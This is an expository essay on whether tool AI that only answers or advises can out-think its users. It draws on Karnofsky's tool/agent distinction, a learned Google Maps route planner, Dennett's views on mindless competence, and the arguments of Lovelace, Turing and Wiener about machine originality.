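# Tool AI That Only Does What It Is Told: Can It Out-Think Its Users?

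## What a tool AI is, and what out-thinking its user would mean

A tool AI is an AI system that works out an answer or a plan and reports it to a person, who decides what to do with it. Google Maps is the standard example. Someone types in a destination, the software compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the person follows it, changes the settings or ignores it. The software often finds a faster route than the driver would have alone, but the driver chooses the destination. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each step.

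Tool AI attracts people who worry about AI safety because it seems to offer the benefits of machine intelligence without a machine that pursues goals in the world. It also appeals to people outside that group, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked for "tools, not colleagues". The question is whether a system that starts nothing of its own can still reason better than its users and contribute thoughts they did not supply. The answer depends largely on what "only does what it is told" and "out-think" mean, and each phrase has several meanings.

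### Karnofsky's distinction

The distinction between tools and agents comes from Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 May that year. LessWrong's entry on tool AI credits him with the term. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. He complained that the Institute took it for granted that any very capable AI would be an agent with something to maximise, and he gave software that everyone already used as a counterexample.

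Tools and agents share their first step. Given a body of data D and a quantity P that the user cares about (minutes saved, say), the program works out which action would score highest on P. The difference lies in what happens next:

```
for each possible action A:
    predict what A would lead to, using data D
    score that outcome on P
best = the action with the highest score

Tool:    report best, its likely consequences and the alternatives
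Agent:   execute best
```

The loop follows a sketch in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an earlier email exchange in which Karnofsky explained his idea to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. The safety argument depends on the last line. Karnofsky argued that a program that ends by reporting contains no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so nobody should expect it to trick the person who reads the report. He called describing it as "wanting" something "a category error". It may still misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first. He also told Tallinn that a sufficiently good tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

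The data set D stays fixed during the calculation. If more data would help, the tool can recommend collecting it and explain why, and a person decides whether to do so. Karnofsky also held that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can choose whether the program's last line acts on the result or displays it. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which he counted as an "agent mode", but the same program could display its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

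A tool can also be turned into an agent. Tallinn pointed out that anyone could attach a short "master" program that queries the tool repeatedly and carries out its answers. Karnofsky and Tallinn largely agreed on this but disagreed about how much it mattered. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you manage to connect the car to it, which he thought no reasonable person would find easy or tempting. Driverless taxis, in which software does control the car, have since become a commercial service.

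In its plain sense, the related term "oracle" means a system that only answers questions, whether or not it has goals. Tallinn passed on a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Karnofsky at first called his imagined system "a form of Oracle". By 2012 he had separated the two, arguing that the Institute's oracles had goals (hostile goals in a locked box, or a carefully designed wish to be helpful) and his tool had none.

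In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong doubted that, in ambitious cases, a person who receives a report really decides. If a user asks a very capable system to end human suffering, the most efficient plan will consist of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, which no one can easily weigh. The user then judges a summary of the plan, so the decision depends on how the tool summarises it. This is hardly a problem with Google Maps, because a driver can see where the route goes. But the more a tool out-thinks its user, the less the user's approval is worth as a check. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Institute and the essayist Gwern Branwen also objected that tools may be no safer than agents and that agents may simply outperform them.

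### What "only does what it is told" can mean

The phrase may describe a system's output: it gives advice and takes no action. Google Maps on a phone fits this description.

It may instead describe where the goals come from. A car that drives itself to the address its passenger entered is acting, and for a long time, but only on an assigned goal. It lacks initiative, which means starting, choosing or extending a task that nobody assigned.

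The phrase may also mean that a system does nothing its programmers did not foresee. People often mean this when they say that a computer only does what someone programmed it to do. This meaning is easy to confuse with the others, but a program that starts nothing on its own can still surprise its programmers. For example, a route planner that learns from data may suggest routes they did not foresee.

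*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes such a planner, developed by a team at Google. A simple planner picks the fastest route, perhaps with hand-tuned penalties for U-turns and unpaved roads. The team wanted the software to learn what drivers prefer, so they trained it on about 110 million trips. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers preferences from behaviour. The program starts with a guess at how attractive each stretch of road is, computes the routes drivers would take if the guess were right, and compares them with the routes people drove. It then raises the value of stretches that drivers used more than predicted, lowers the value of those they used less, and repeats. The largest version had 360 million adjustable numbers and could give an individual stretch of road its own value.

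In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked one road as private property because it had a gate, which is never closed. The error put a heavy penalty on the road, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. In training, the program learned to give the gated stretch a bonus large enough to offset the penalty, though no programmer had written a rule about the gate.

So this planner only gives advice, works only on the destinations people enter, and still did something its makers had not specified. They had foreseen corrections of that general kind, and chose a model with a separate number for each stretch of road partly because such models tend to expose errors in the data. But they could not have listed the errors beforehand. The same will be true of any system that learns from more data than its makers can read, whether it acts or only advises.

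### What "out-think" can mean

Out-thinking someone usually means giving a better answer to the question they asked. There seems to be a strong case that route planners do this. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) put GPS devices in the vehicles of Minneapolis–St. Paul residents and compared the routes they drove with the quickest routes a computer could find between the same points. Only about 34% of trips followed the quickest route exactly. The figure was 13.5% for commutes, which drivers presumably know best, though commutes are also longer and leave more room to deviate. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* made a similar comparison and found an exact match for around 28% of routes.

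The margin was usually small. About half of the trips in the Minneapolis data came within 30 seconds of the computed best time, and almost 90% came within five minutes. The average commute there lasts 24 minutes. An app would probably save less time than the study's figures suggest, because Zhu and Levinson calculated the quickest routes from travel times that the same vehicles had recorded, while an app has to predict those times before the driver sets off.

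Whether a planner is "better" also depends on the standard, and the Google team used a different one. They counted a route as correct if it exactly matched the route a person had driven. Worldwide, the fastest-route rule matched 38.9% of trips, the rule with hand-tuned penalties 42.8% and the learned planner 49.6%. This measure treats the driver's route as right by definition, so even a perfect score could not show that the planner beats drivers. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so the app had presumably influenced many of the choices it was scored against. Still, a system that copies drivers in general can easily be better than one particular driver. A visitor to Nottingham who follows the learned planner benefits from what it learned about the gate from thousands of local trips.

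It is harder to produce a correct result that nobody had. The gate does not qualify, since people who drove that road knew it was open. A more specialised kind of route-finding program has produced such a result. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports a solution to a huge instance of the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of places. Mathematicians built a table of 3,361,795,003 travel times, one for each pair of bars, and their computation produced a tour of just over 178 days and a proof that no shorter one exists. Although people picked the problem and the proof holds only relative to the travel times in the table, nobody had that tour before or could have worked it out by hand.

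Out-thinking can also mean seeing that the user has asked the wrong question. For example, drivers often ask for the fastest route when they would prefer another. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) cites a web survey in which drivers named speed as the factor they considered most. When asked in the same survey to pick a route home from work on a mock navigation screen, 49.1% chose the fuel-efficient one and 18.4% the fastest. Zhu and Levinson suggest that dropping off children, stopping for coffee or simply liking a road may explain some of the slower routes in their data. The learned planner partly accounts for this because its values reflect whatever drivers as a group prefer to speed, but it cannot work out why one driver is making this trip today.

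The Independent's *Google Maps warns users when their destination is going to be shut* (2015) describes the closest Google Maps comes to questioning a request. The app compares the expected arrival time with the destination's opening hours and warns the user if the place may be closed by then. It does not warn someone driving to a wedding that took place the day before. Programmers anticipated the first mistake and wrote a check for it, so the app is doing a task assigned by its makers, not the user, rather than acting on its own initiative, though the alert can look like insight to the driver.

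Evidence about AI systems in general is more useful for judging some of these abilities than others. Researchers can test whether a system gives better answers than experts by asking both the same questions and having judges compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. They can confirm a new result with a proof or an experiment. The ability to find better questions is much harder to test, because the test's designer has usually already chosen the question.

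### Today's systems

Whether a large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, is a tool or an agent depends mostly on how people set it up. The model takes in text and produces more text. A programmer who asks it why her code crashes, reads the reply and makes the change herself is using it as an oracle. Someone else can place the same model inside a harness, which is software that gives it memory, tools and repeated steps. The resulting system is an agent that runs the code, reads the error message, edits the file and tries again until the tests pass. The harness is a more developed version of the "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011. Such an agent may still do only what it is told, in the sense of working on assigned goals, but it no longer does so once it extends the task.

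Developers begin with imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what people did or wrote. A language model learns this way from enormous quantities of human text. The Google planner is trained similarly, but it infers the preferences behind people's trips instead of copying their turns directly. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own attempts, such as winning a game or writing a program that passes its tests. A model may therefore have acted a great deal in training even if its users only ask it questions.

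Karnofsky and Tallinn had discussed whether a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error, and Karnofsky thought this unpromising. He supposed the machine would need a perfect simulation of the whole world, and he expected people to understand and formalise intelligence first. Developers instead built general systems by training them, without that understanding. This affects his distinction between tools and agents more than his forecast. His tool had a visible loop that scored actions, and a programmer could choose whether its last line reported the result or executed it. Nobody can identify such a loop inside a language model. The choice between reporting and executing is now made in the harness, the software around the model, and whoever deploys the model can change it.

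## What Dennett argued about "mindless slaves" and intelligent tools

Daniel Dennett, who taught philosophy at Tufts University for almost fifty years and died in April 2024, wanted people to keep AI systems as tools. He once called such a system a "mindless slave", but he thought that mindless systems could beat experts at their own work, partly because they were mindless. On separate questions, which need different evidence, he doubted that the systems of his day could act for reasons and wondered whether computers have the right internal organisation for creative thought.

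### Power without a mind

Dennett (2015) wrote *The Singularity* in response to a question the website Edge asked its contributors, "What do you think about machines that think?" The title refers to the supposed moment when AI surpasses its creators in intelligence and takes over the world. Dennett compared this idea to an urban legend and complained that alarm about it distracted people from a nearer danger. He thought people were about to hand control of their affairs to machines that cannot think, through small steps that each made sense.

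Each step toward relying on machines makes sense because the machine is better at the job. Nobody does long arithmetic on paper when a calculator is faster and almost perfectly reliable. A GPS unit "can't think in any meaningful sense", yet it tracks its owner's location better than the owner does. Dennett wrote that doctors increasingly depended on diagnostic systems "provably more reliable than any human diagnostician". If IBM's Watson proved better than experts at diagnosis, he thought, doctors would have a moral duty to use it, and one who defied it would be asking for a malpractice suit. He saw no line of work that was clearly off limits to machines, and imagined hand-made law and even hand-made science surviving as crafts, like artisanal pottery.

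Dennett cited no studies for the sentence about diagnosticians, and the sentence about Watson begins with "if". The essay is therefore poor evidence that machines had overtaken doctors by 2015, but it clearly shows what he believed a mindless system could do.

Dennett used the phrase "mindless slave" in explaining why such systems do so well. He wrote that what is inside a clever machine "gains its power precisely by not adding the overhead of a human mind", although the public imagines a humanlike agent there. He counted distractibility, worries, emotional commitments, memories and allegiances as overhead. To support this, he pointed out that early researchers distinguished artificial intelligence, which was supposed to get a job done by any means that worked, from cognitive simulation, which was supposed to copy human thought, including its mistakes. The recent successes had come largely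 from giving up on copying human thought and using computers to find patterns in huge amounts of data.

Leaving out the parts of a human mind that Dennett counts as overhead helps with some tasks and hurts with others. It helps that a calculator does not get bored after hours of use. But a doctor who remembers a patient's last visit makes a better diagnosis, and programmers now add memory to language models through a harness because the models can do more with it.

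Dennett had no objection to handing over "the drudgery of thought" to machines, as long as people maintain their own skills and do not delude themselves about how much the machines understand. He feared "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". The warning implies that the machines are competent at something. For example, a program that picks the likeliest disease from a chart may be excellent at that, and a hospital that relies on it may start letting it decide who gets an operation, but its record on diagnosis would not show that it can weigh what an elderly patient would want.

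### Competence without comprehension

Dennett called doing something well without understanding it "competence without comprehension". He explained the idea through Charles Darwin and Alan Turing in a 2013 talk at Oxford.

Natural selection produces good designs without a designer who understands them, though most people before Darwin assumed one was necessary. Animals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit whatever helped. After enough generations, this produces wings and eyes without anyone knowing what they are for. A nineteenth-century critic called this idea a "strange inversion of reasoning". In an interview with The Freethinker about his 2023 memoir, Dennett agreed that it was a strange inversion and called it the best one ever.

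Turing did something similar for arithmetic. "Computer" was once a job title, and the people who held it, many of them women with mathematics degrees, understood what they were calculating. Turing realised that the work did not require this understanding. To add 47 and 38, you look up 7 and 8 in a table, write down 5, carry 1, and look up the next pair. Each step is so simple that a machine can follow it without any notion of what a number is, and programmers can combine such steps into programs of any complexity.

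The boats of Breton fishermen, an example that Dennett took from the French philosopher Alain, fall somewhere between the two. Boatbuilders copy the boats that come back, and bad designs sink, so over time the boats become more seaworthy whether or not the builders' theories about them are right.

The boat example also shows why comprehension is useful. Selection by the sea works only on boats that someone has already built, and bad designs are discovered by losing boats. A builder who knows why a hull is stable can design one for waters where nobody has sailed. Dennett allowed that the builders' ideas might speed things up a little. He seems to have underrated this, since much of what people pay experts for is the ability to handle a new case without failing first.

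Dennett thought competence without comprehension was found in people as well as machines. An Australian termite mound and Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona look remarkably alike. Gaudí had blueprints and manifestos, while no termite has a plan, but his brain consisted of billions of neurons, each more clueless than a termite. Comprehension therefore has to come from parts that have none. Dennett thought this happened mostly through culture, which fills brains with words and other "thinking tools" that people pick up from one another. If he was right, showing that a machine's components are mindless does not prove that the machine understands nothing.

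### Reasons and goals

*Wired* magazine published Dennett's fullest statement about tools four years after the Edge essay, adapting it from his chapter in *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays on AI. Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, took up a remark by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that thinking machines are "helpless by themselves". He described current AI as "parasitic on human intelligence", since it takes in whatever people have produced and extracts the patterns. The passage that follows contains an argument, which in steps runs roughly like this:

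1. Present AI systems extract patterns from material that people produced.
2. To transcend that material, a system would have to think about its own thinking and its own goals.
3. This takes goals, strategies, and capacities for self-criticism and innovation.
4. Present systems do not (yet) have these.
5. So present systems cannot (yet) transcend their databases.

Whether the conclusion is true depends on what "transcend" means. If it means giving better answers than the people who supplied the data, the conclusion is false, and Dennett did not believe it. Later in the same essay, he granted that experts, too, will have good grounds for preferring a powerful AI tool's verdict to their own. A system that learns from thousands of doctors can keep what most of them got right and drop many of their individual mistakes without reflecting on anything. The Google planner did much the same with what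 drivers knew about the gate in Nottingham.

If "transcend" instead means producing results that nobody had before, step 2 is false by Dennett's own account. He spent much of his career arguing that this kind of novelty needs no reflection. Natural selection involves no goals or self-criticism, yet it produced the first eyes. He might answer that the products of selection are tested in the world, while a pattern-finder has only its database. But then the pattern-finder would be lacking trial and error, which a program can use without thinking about its own thinking.

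The argument works best if transcending means arriving at new goals. The passage mentions the machines' "own goals", and it makes sense that a system with no goals of its own cannot examine them and decide that something else is more worth doing. This matters less than it might appear for whether a tool can tell its user that he has asked the wrong question. A system that knows a lot about people can notice that a question makes no sense, or that people who ask it usually want something else. It needs goals of its own only if nobody would have recognised the better question as serving their goals.

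The complaint about parasites also applies to people. Dennett described Gaudí's mind as dependent on words and techniques that other people had made. He thought that people could criticise what they had absorbed and that machines could not, but he qualified this with "(yet)" and was writing about the systems of 2019. Developers have since trained language models to write out their working, look for mistakes and try again before they answer. This is self-criticism of a sort, although it serves a goal that somebody else set.

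Dennett's test for an agent was whether it can be "moved by reasons", a phrase he credited to Immanuel Kant. If you tell a friend who is driving you home that the road passes a school, he may slow down or avoid that road from now on. He changes what he does, and perhaps what he cares about, because he sees the point. A navigation app will also change its route if someone enters a lower speed limit, but nobody has persuaded it of anything. Dennett thought all present AI was like the app in this respect. He argued that these systems were helpless because they were not agents, not because someone had shackled them.

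Chatbots make the test harder to apply. They often change an answer when a user objects, but they give way to bad objections as well as good ones, so a changed answer is weak evidence that a reason moved them. A better test would press good and bad objections equally hard and check whether the system yields only to the good ones. Passing would still leave open whether a reason could change the system's goals as well as its answers, and Dennett cared about both.

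Dennett called strong AI, meaning a general artificial intelligence, "possible in principle but not desirable", and said that artificial agents could in principle be as autonomous and self-creating as any person. His objection was moral. He once asked students in a seminar to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thought the difficulty was what happens if the robot breaks its promise. Locking it up barely inconveniences it, and dismantling it does not kill it if someone has kept a copy of the software. People can trust each other's promises partly because they have something to lose, unlike a robot that anyone can restore from a backup.

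Dennett recommended building systems "rather like oracles", with no conscience, no fear of death and no loves or hates. He expected them to be "boxes of truths (if we're lucky)" with some falsehoods mixed in. He wanted the law to require their operators to be licensed, as pharmacists and crane drivers are. To get a licence, an operator would have to pass a sort of inverted Turing test. Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, would become a test of the human judge, who would fail unless he could find the gaps in what the system understands.

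*Consciousness Not Needed*, a reply on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, raises the good objection that consciousness lets people consider imagined situations, spot what is relevant from scratch and "rise above the current set of inputs". These abilities would be useful in planning and management, and perhaps in self-driving vehicles. Dennett answered that the world already has plenty of conscious agents for any task that needs one. But people are slow, and much of this work is tedious. If reflection is as valuable as Dennett thought, there will be demand for machines that can reflect. The post also questions whether fear of punishment is the only ground for keeping a promise.

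### The debate with Chalmers, and Russell's question

A few weeks after the *Wired* essay appeared, Dennett defended his position against David Chalmers in front of more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn. Chalmers is a philosopher at New York University best known for his work on consciousness. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) is the transcript of the event, which John Brockman, the editor of *Possible Minds*, moderated.

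Chalmers found Dennett's proposal attractive but doubted that it would last. He compared it to Google Maps, then described how navigation changed in Tesla's cars. For a long time the car displayed a route and the driver followed it. Then Tesla added a "navigate on autopilot" button, which let the car steer and change freeways by itself within limits. Chalmers expected the same in war. An AI system might at first only advise a soldier about targets, but it would be so much faster than the soldier that an army in a serious conflict would let it fire. He saw similar incentives in finance and science.

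Dennett called the market pressure towards autonomous AI "a real and important issue" and offered no way of stopping it. If it did lead to genuinely autonomous AI, he said, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". His licensing scheme could slow the process by making companies pay for systems that exceed their competence. But licensing a tool's operator does little when the owner wants a system that doesn't need one.

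The two men also meant different things by autonomy. Dennett equated it with free will, and joked about a cartoon in which a self-driving car objects to its "slave name". Chalmers suggested a plainer definition, that a system is autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. He said that this may not require consciousness, and that what matters for safety is what a system can do. Dennett's worry about persons made of software is therefore largely separate from Chalmers's worry about cars and weapons. A society could follow Dennett's advice never to build an artificial colleague and still end up with machines that act without anyone's approval.

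The computer scientist Stuart Russell had sent in a question on the same issue. He asked whether there was a middle ground between conscious entities and tools, namely programs with explicit goals that could be "arbitrarily competent" and yet not conscious. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Chalmers had already mentioned that programs in the related AlphaZero family taught themselves the game without a database of human games, although people supplied the rules and decided what counted as winning.

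Dennett agreed that the middle ground exists. He said very intelligent systems need not be conscious "in any interesting way". Human consciousness, in his view, depends on the ability to examine one's own internal states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. He thought no other animal could do this. But a system can do a great deal without this ability, such as using Judea Pearl's mathematical methods for working out what causes what. An audience member later asked whether a superintelligence might not think. Dennett replied by describing what he called a Popperian creature, after the philosopher Karl Popper, which tests its hypotheses before acting on them. He said a creature can get "all the benefits" of this while being completely unconscious.

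This is a large concession, because it means a system could form hypotheses, test them and discover something new without meeting any of the conditions the *Wired* essay set for transcending a database. It also leaves AlphaGo without a clear place in Dennett's scheme, since a program that pursues a win is more than an adviser but much less than a colleague.

Dennett did think reflection was needed for unfamiliar problems. He quoted a definition of intelligence from the psychologist Jean Piaget, as improved by Guy Claxton: "knowing what to do when you don't know what to do". Instinct and training cover familiar situations, but a really intelligent creature that meets a problem neither has prepared it for will think about the problem. Dennett said this requires the recursive self-examination he had described. This may be the nearest he came to saying that an unreflective machine must fall short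 of its user. It is hard to reconcile with what he had just said about Popperian creatures, since testing hypotheses is a good way to deal with an unfamiliar problem. He could have replied that such a creature needs a stock of hypotheses and a standard of success to begin with, and that reflection matters when these turn out to be wrong, but he did not develop the point that evening.

Dennett also did not think that humans would remain in control of scientific discovery. He said scientists were already using black boxes to find patterns in large datasets: "We're making oracles and trusting them." People might even have proofs that the answers were reliable without anyone knowing how the system reached them. He expected individual great scientists to matter less as understanding spread across teams, and wondered whether the Nobel Prizes would have to be abolished.

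### Neurons that compete

Dennett told the Brooklyn audience that deep learning had produced wonderful "pattern-finding fabrics", but that nobody had yet made them into anything like an agent. By then he had spent a decade wondering what kind of machinery an agent needs.

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) explained how he had changed his mind. In the 1970s he had defended a way of explaining intelligence without a little man in the head who does the real thinking. You divide a clever system into a committee of less clever ones, and keep dividing until each member's task is so simple, like picking the larger of two numbers, that a machine can replace it. He still thought this was basically right, but he regretted the word "committee", which suggested an orderly office, and he had come to see that neurons are very unlike the parts of a computer.

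Computers and brains differ in how their parts get what they need. A computer's designers give every circuit enough electricity, whether or not it is doing anything useful, and a scheduler allots processor time by priority. Neurons are living cells that need energy and raw materials. Dennett came to believe that they compete for these, and that the winners are those that connect most effectively and gain influence in the brain's networks. He thought this difference explained the common feeling that a computer could never care about anything. He wrote that a computer's internal economy has no risks or opportunities, "so it doesn't have to care", and that silicon is no worse a material for caring than flesh.

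In 2008 this claim was about caring and emotional control. In his Oxford talk five years later, Dennett extended it to intelligence. He compared conventional computing to a centrally planned economy and the brain to a capitalist free-for-all, and cited the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich's experiments on how brains rewire themselves. Merzenich mapped the area of a monkey's brain that responded to each finger, sewed two fingers together for a few weeks and mapped the brain again. One smaller area now served both fingers, and the freed tissue was doing other work. Dennett explained this by saying that neurons without work die, so they look for more. He knew of nothing close to this in computer hardware. He said a competitive economy like the brain's may also be a prerequisite for truly creative, open-ended intelligence.

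The claim hedged by that "maybe" goes well beyond the evidence. Merzenich's monkey experiments show that brain tissue can find new uses, but not that competition for resources causes this, much less that creative thought depends on such competition. Dennett presented much of this part of the talk as speculation, and in the same hour he called himself a defender of strong AI and of the idea that the brain is a computer.

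Dennett was also contrasting the brain with an older kind of machine than today's. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020) he said that "there is no traffic cop in your head", whereas traditional AI has a controller at the top that parcels out tasks. A trained neural network has no such controller either. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no programmer wrote a routine to direct them. So half of Dennett's contrast no longer holds for the leading systems. The other half still does, because a network's electricity supply does not depend on what each number contributes.

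Much of Dennett's change of mind came from Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist whose book *Incomplete Nature* appeared in 2011. Deacon starts with an organism's need to capture energy, repair itself and stay alive. AI researchers had put off studying this self-maintenance because they assumed that they could study learning and reasoning first, since a chess program gets its power from a wall socket.

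Deacon thought that this would lead them to the wrong architecture altogether. One of his reasons concerns information. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory measures how much information a message carries, but it assumes a sender and a receiver and does not explain why a message matters to anyone. Some messages matter to an organism because its survival depends on them. A computer has no such stake, and it depends on its users for power, upkeep and the meaning of what it displays. Deacon said that its apparent agency "is just the displaced agency of some human designer", a remark that the blog post *Getting things clear* (2011) quotes from a review.

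If Deacon is right, a computer has no purposes of its own, but it does not follow that its answers are worse. A calculator's user has to interpret its display and change its battery, yet the sum is still correct. Jaeger (2023) later made a similar argument explicitly about goals, that living systems can set their own because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm's target comes from an external agent. This is a reason to doubt that a tool will develop initiative, but the tool could still out-think all its users on the tasks they assign.

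Dennett never fully agreed with Deacon. In his review of Deacon's book, quoted in the Conscious Entities blog post *Romantic science or something missing* (2014), he divided thinkers into an Enlightenment camp, where he put himself with Darwin and Turing, and a Romantic one that distrusts mechanical explanations of life and mind. He said that Deacon had him "re-examining fundamental working assumptions". In Oxford, though, he called the book very important but said he disagreed with it. A talk abstract, AI-Humanity's *Desire homuncularism*, credits Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* with the suggestion that genuine minds need parts with simpler forms of caring and agency. *Dennett recants* (2017), another Conscious Entities post, notes that he still left open the possibility of conscious computers.

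An obvious reply to the argument from competition is that software can compete. A programmer can write a population of small programs that bid for memory and processor time, and delete the losers. Researchers have bred programs this way for decades. The chip underneath still supplies every circuit evenly, but that should not matter if what counts is which parts gain influence. Dennett could not easily resist this reply, because he had told his Oxford audience that a stock exchange is a computation and would remain one after computers replaced the shouting traders. Deacon could answer that a deleted program has lost nothing, because it was never keeping itself alive. But this is again a point about caring, and has little bearing on how good the surviving programs' answers are.

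Another reply is that very different foundations can support similar structures. A single mutation can turn a fly's antennae into legs, which suggests that its genes are organised in modules that can move as a whole, even though evolution looks like a long series of small random changes. Programmers also build in modules, on hardware that doesn't require them. If evolution and engineering produce the same kind of organisation from such different starting points, we can infer little about what the finished systems can do from the difference between neurons and transistors. This weakens Dennett's inference without refuting it, since two modular systems can still differ in other important ways.

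Neurons may not be very selfish. In *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, a forum discussion, one participant thought the early death of many neurons might favour those that look after themselves, but doubted that neurons vary enough for this to happen. Another answered that they vary considerably. Dennett noted that neurons do not multiply, so any selection among them cannot build up improvements over generations as it does among animals. An experiment could test whether competition makes a system more creative by giving two systems the same task and the same computing power, and making the parts of only one compete for that power. If Dennett's conjecture is right, the competitive system will be more creative, but he reported no such comparison.

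### Counterfeit people

In 2023, when chatbots could already hold conversations that many people took for human, Dennett published a warning in *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes. He called digital systems that pass for real people "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", said they could destroy economies and human freedom, and wanted the law to ban anyone from creating them.

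Dennett's tone in his 2023 warning is much darker than in 2015, but he does not take back anything he had said about performance. He had worried earlier that people would credit machines with more understanding than they had. By 2023 machines imitated people so well that this mistake was hard to avoid. The danger comes from their skill at imitation, and it would exist even if no chatbot ever had a goal or grasped a reason.

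In an interview with The Freethinker from the same period, Dennett said that machines can be "a little bit conscious" and that no sharp line separates conscious things from the rest. The interview does not discuss language models, but it is in some tension with the *Wired* essay. It would be strange if consciousness came in degrees and being moved by reasons did not, yet in 2019 he had written that AI systems were not agents at all. *Consciousness Not Needed* had already noted that he would once have treated agency as a concept with fuzzy edges. It would be more consistent with the rest of his philosophy to ask how far a given system can examine its own thinking and respond to reasons, and to expect the answer to change as developers improve it.

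Dennett's colleagues took up these questions at a symposium in his honour at Tufts in October 2025. According to Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?*, Chalmers described a chatbot as a "quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires", close to the middle ground Russell had asked about. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, said that language models were "incredibly smart" and performed at superhuman levels on many tests, but he did not think they were conscious in any meaningful way, because they have no self-sustaining activity inside. His reason resembles Deacon's. Like Dennett in 2015, Scheutz thought a system could perform at superhuman levels without having a mind.

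## Whether a program can return more than its makers put in

The best-known argument that a computer cannot contribute anything of its own comes from Ada Lovelace. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, she warned readers not to expect too much of it. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People still quote this to argue that a program can give back only what its makers put in.

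Lovelace herself pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as somebody knew which operations to perform. One of her examples was the motion of the Moon, which several astronomers had calculated by hand. Of about 295 coefficients in their results, fourteen differed in sign, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She thought the engine would remove errors of calculation entirely. If so, it would have given the astronomers better answers than they could get themselves, using methods they had supplied.

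She also imagined people inventing arbitrary mathematical laws and using the engine to deduce results that nobody would otherwise have thought to look for, though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement". She denied that the engine could anticipate a mathematical truth. A person had to see that something was worth working out and tell the engine how.

### Turing's reply

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the same paper that proposed his conversation test. He agreed that the machines she knew about gave her no reason to think they could originate anything, but said she had not shown that no machine could. The Analytical Engine was also a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the engine could have too, with the right program, but this leaves open whether any of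 them can.

A common variant of the objection is that machines never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work didn't just grow from a seed planted by their teachers or follow from well-known principles. His question shows that a strict enough standard of originality would disqualify people as well, but not that machines are creative.

Another variant is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry what they would do and got it wrong. This reply is weak, since a car that fails to start also surprises its owner. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that the same would be true of surprise at a book or another person. He was right, but his answer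 doesn't show how to tell whether a machine has found something or its operator has made a mistake.

He then explained why people find the objection convincing. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that has a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were true, a machine that worked out consequences would only tell its makers what they already knew. But a person can know all the rules of chess and still lose, because knowing the rules doesn't reveal the best moves. So there is value in "the mere working out of consequences".

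Later in the paper, Turing suggested making a machine that learns by building something like a child's mind and educating it, partly with signals of reward and punishment. He had tried this with a small machine, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. The teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, whereas a programmer in ordinary computing tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought Lovelace's phrase about ordering a machine to perform sounded strange once people were teaching machines this way.

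Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough one the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are like the small pile and produce, on average, less than one idea for each idea they are given, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" too. The comparison suits the question of whether a tool can contribute thought, because somebody still has to supply the first idea. But Turing offered no evidence for an answer, and he admitted the comparison was not a convincing argument.

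### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener argued that Lovelace's view was dangerous as well as wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He thought the belief gave people false comfort, because they concluded from it that they could always step in and change what the machine was doing.

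Wiener's main evidence was a program for playing checkers, developed at IBM. A simple program of this kind gives every possible move a score:

```
score = w1 × (pieces gained or lost)
      + w2 × (command of the board)
      + w3 × (freedom to move)
      + ...
```

The program then plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it again. A learning program stops from time to time to review its earlier games, works out which weights would have best matched the won games rather than the lost ones, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. Their opponents said the programs showed originality, both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

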